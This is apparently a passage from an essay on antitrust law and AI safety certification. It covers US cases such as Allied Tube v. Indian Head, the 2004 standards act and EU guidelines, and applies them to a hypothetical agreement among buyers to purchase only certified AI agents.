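Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court accepted that a company acting alone may generally choose whom it deals with, unless it is trying to create or maintain a monopoly. Microsoft can therefore demand outside proof from every AI supplier, even if some suppliers think the proof is worthless. A dominant company has less freedom in both the United States and Europe.

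Several buyers can require the same test without breaking section 1 of the Sherman Act if each decides separately. For example, three banks could read the same report on AI agents and each lawfully decide to buy only certified ones. If the banks promised one another to do so, they would have made an agreement, and a court may consider whether it unreasonably restrains trade. An uncertified seller loses the same three customers either way, so a lawsuit may depend on what the banks wrote to each other.

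The difference matters in practice because a bank that decides alone can change its mind when a good uncertified product appears, and has a reason to do so if its rivals are slow to notice. A bank that has promised to refuse uncertified products may feel unable to buy it, however good it is.

### How American law changed after 1961

Courts have since become more willing to consider the reasons for a joint refusal. According to *Issues Related to Nonprice Agreements*, a legal handbook chapter, the turning point was *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), in which a purchasing cooperative had expelled a member. The Supreme Court declined to treat the expulsion as illegal per se. It would presume harm only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something that rivals needed to compete.

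In other cases a court applies the *rule of reason*, weighing the damage to competition against the benefits. The gas distributors might well still lose today, because a burner maker's customers cannot do without gas. But a seller shut out of only part of a market usually has to show that competition suffered, which is close to what the Court of Appeals had required of Radiant Burners.

The next important case was about who writes the standard. The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments copy into law. Insurers, inspectors and testing laboratories follow it too. The code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, wanted the code to allow that too. One of the association's professional panels agreed, and the proposal then needed a simple majority at the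 1980 annual meeting.

Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, agreed with others in the steel business to pack the meeting. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Indian Head sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, according to Judge Lumbard's appeal court opinion. Competition law triples such awards, so this one would become $11.4 million.

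Allied Tube argued that it had only been lobbying, since governments routinely adopted the code. American law protects people who ask the government to restrict trade, even if they do so to hurt a competitor. The *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae* addresses whether a private agreement to exclude a rival's product gets this protection "merely because" governments later use the standard.

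In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the antitrust immunity for lobbying government did not protect a company that had influenced a private association's electrical code. An association whose members compete with each other is not a legislature, even if legislatures adopt its code. Allied Tube had fully complied with the association's rules, but this was no defence because the rules did not stop members with a financial interest from biasing the result. The Court held the company liable for the harm the code caused in the market apart from its adoption into law.

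Competition law would therefore have allowed a face recognition company to lobby Virginia's legislature for a test that favoured its own software. But the company could have owed its rivals damages if it had packed a private committee to get the same test and buyers had then followed the committee.

According to a report from the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also proposed regulating certifiers directly in 1978. Its rule would have required all certifiers to give buyers certain information with each seal. The FTC never adopted the rule.

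Congress later gave standards bodies some protection through the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. Courts must apply the rule of reason to a body's work on standards, including its use of them to assess products. If the body has notified the Justice Department and the FTC of its activities, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, not triple that amount. To qualify, the body must be open, work by consensus, balance its members' interests and let people appeal.

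The act does not protect the companies that take part. If it had been in force in 1980, it could have helped the fire association but not Allied Tube. It also does not cover buyers who agree among themselves to reject uncertified products.

### A hypothetical agreement among buyers of AI agents

Suppose six large American companies agree to buy AI agents only from sellers certified under a new safety scheme, which three leading developers helped write. The six companies account for 60% of business spending on agents, and the certificate costs $100,000 a year. A small developer that cannot get certified sues them all.

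Because the six have made an agreement, section 1 applies, and they cannot rely on Microsoft's freedom to set its own terms. The small developer would probably still have to win under the rule of reason, because other companies can buy an agent without a certificate, whereas no one can use a burner without gas. If the developer would earn a margin of $500,000 a year in an open market, the agreement puts $300,000 of that at risk. If the six companies made only 10% of purchases, it would put $50,000 at risk, and a court would be less likely to find harm to competition.

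The strength of the developer's case would depend largely on why it has no certificate. Its case is weak if it failed a published test and got a clear explanation, or if it simply didn't want to pay $100,000, which is well below the $300,000 at stake. Its case is far stronger if no fee would get it the certificate, either because its rivals can vote on its application or because the scheme demands something that has little to do with safety and that only a very large developer can supply.

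Leading developers could help write the scheme without making it unlawful. They know a lot about how agents fail, and a safety test written without them might be a bad one. But Sagers (2018), a law professor, observes that some participants in a standards body ordinarily have a financial stake in its work and might use their influence against competitors. After *Allied Tube*, the developers would want to show that they gave advice but did not make the decisions, and that a rejected seller could appeal to people who do not compete with it.

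The buyers' motives matter as well. Companies that only use agents have no obvious reason to exclude a good small seller, because more competition would bring them lower prices. The burner makers in Illinois, by contrast, had a strong reason to keep a rival off the market. A court would be more suspicious if one of the six also sold agents.

The six companies would then have to justify the agreement. Evidence that certified agents leak customers' data or make costly mistakes less often than uncertified ones would help, but none exists yet for AIUC-1, and a newer scheme would be even less likely to have it. They might instead argue that they need certified agents to protect themselves from lawsuits. Hurwitz and Lu's survey of how American courts use technical standards in injury and product liability cases weakens that argument. It found that compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive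 and that failing to comply is rarely enough to lose a case.

The buyers would find it hardest to explain why they had to promise each other anything. They could have paid for the tests together, published the results and let each company decide what to buy. Each buyer would have known just as much about the agents, and the small developer could still have tried to persuade it to buy.

The promise would also raise problems under European competition law. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors treat standard setting as normally lawful if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, everyone can get access to the standard on fair terms and nobody has to follow it. Under the promise, sellers would have to follow the standard to do business with the six companies. The companies could still defend the agreement by showing that it made agents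 safer and that customers shared the benefit, but they would need the same evidence an American court would want.
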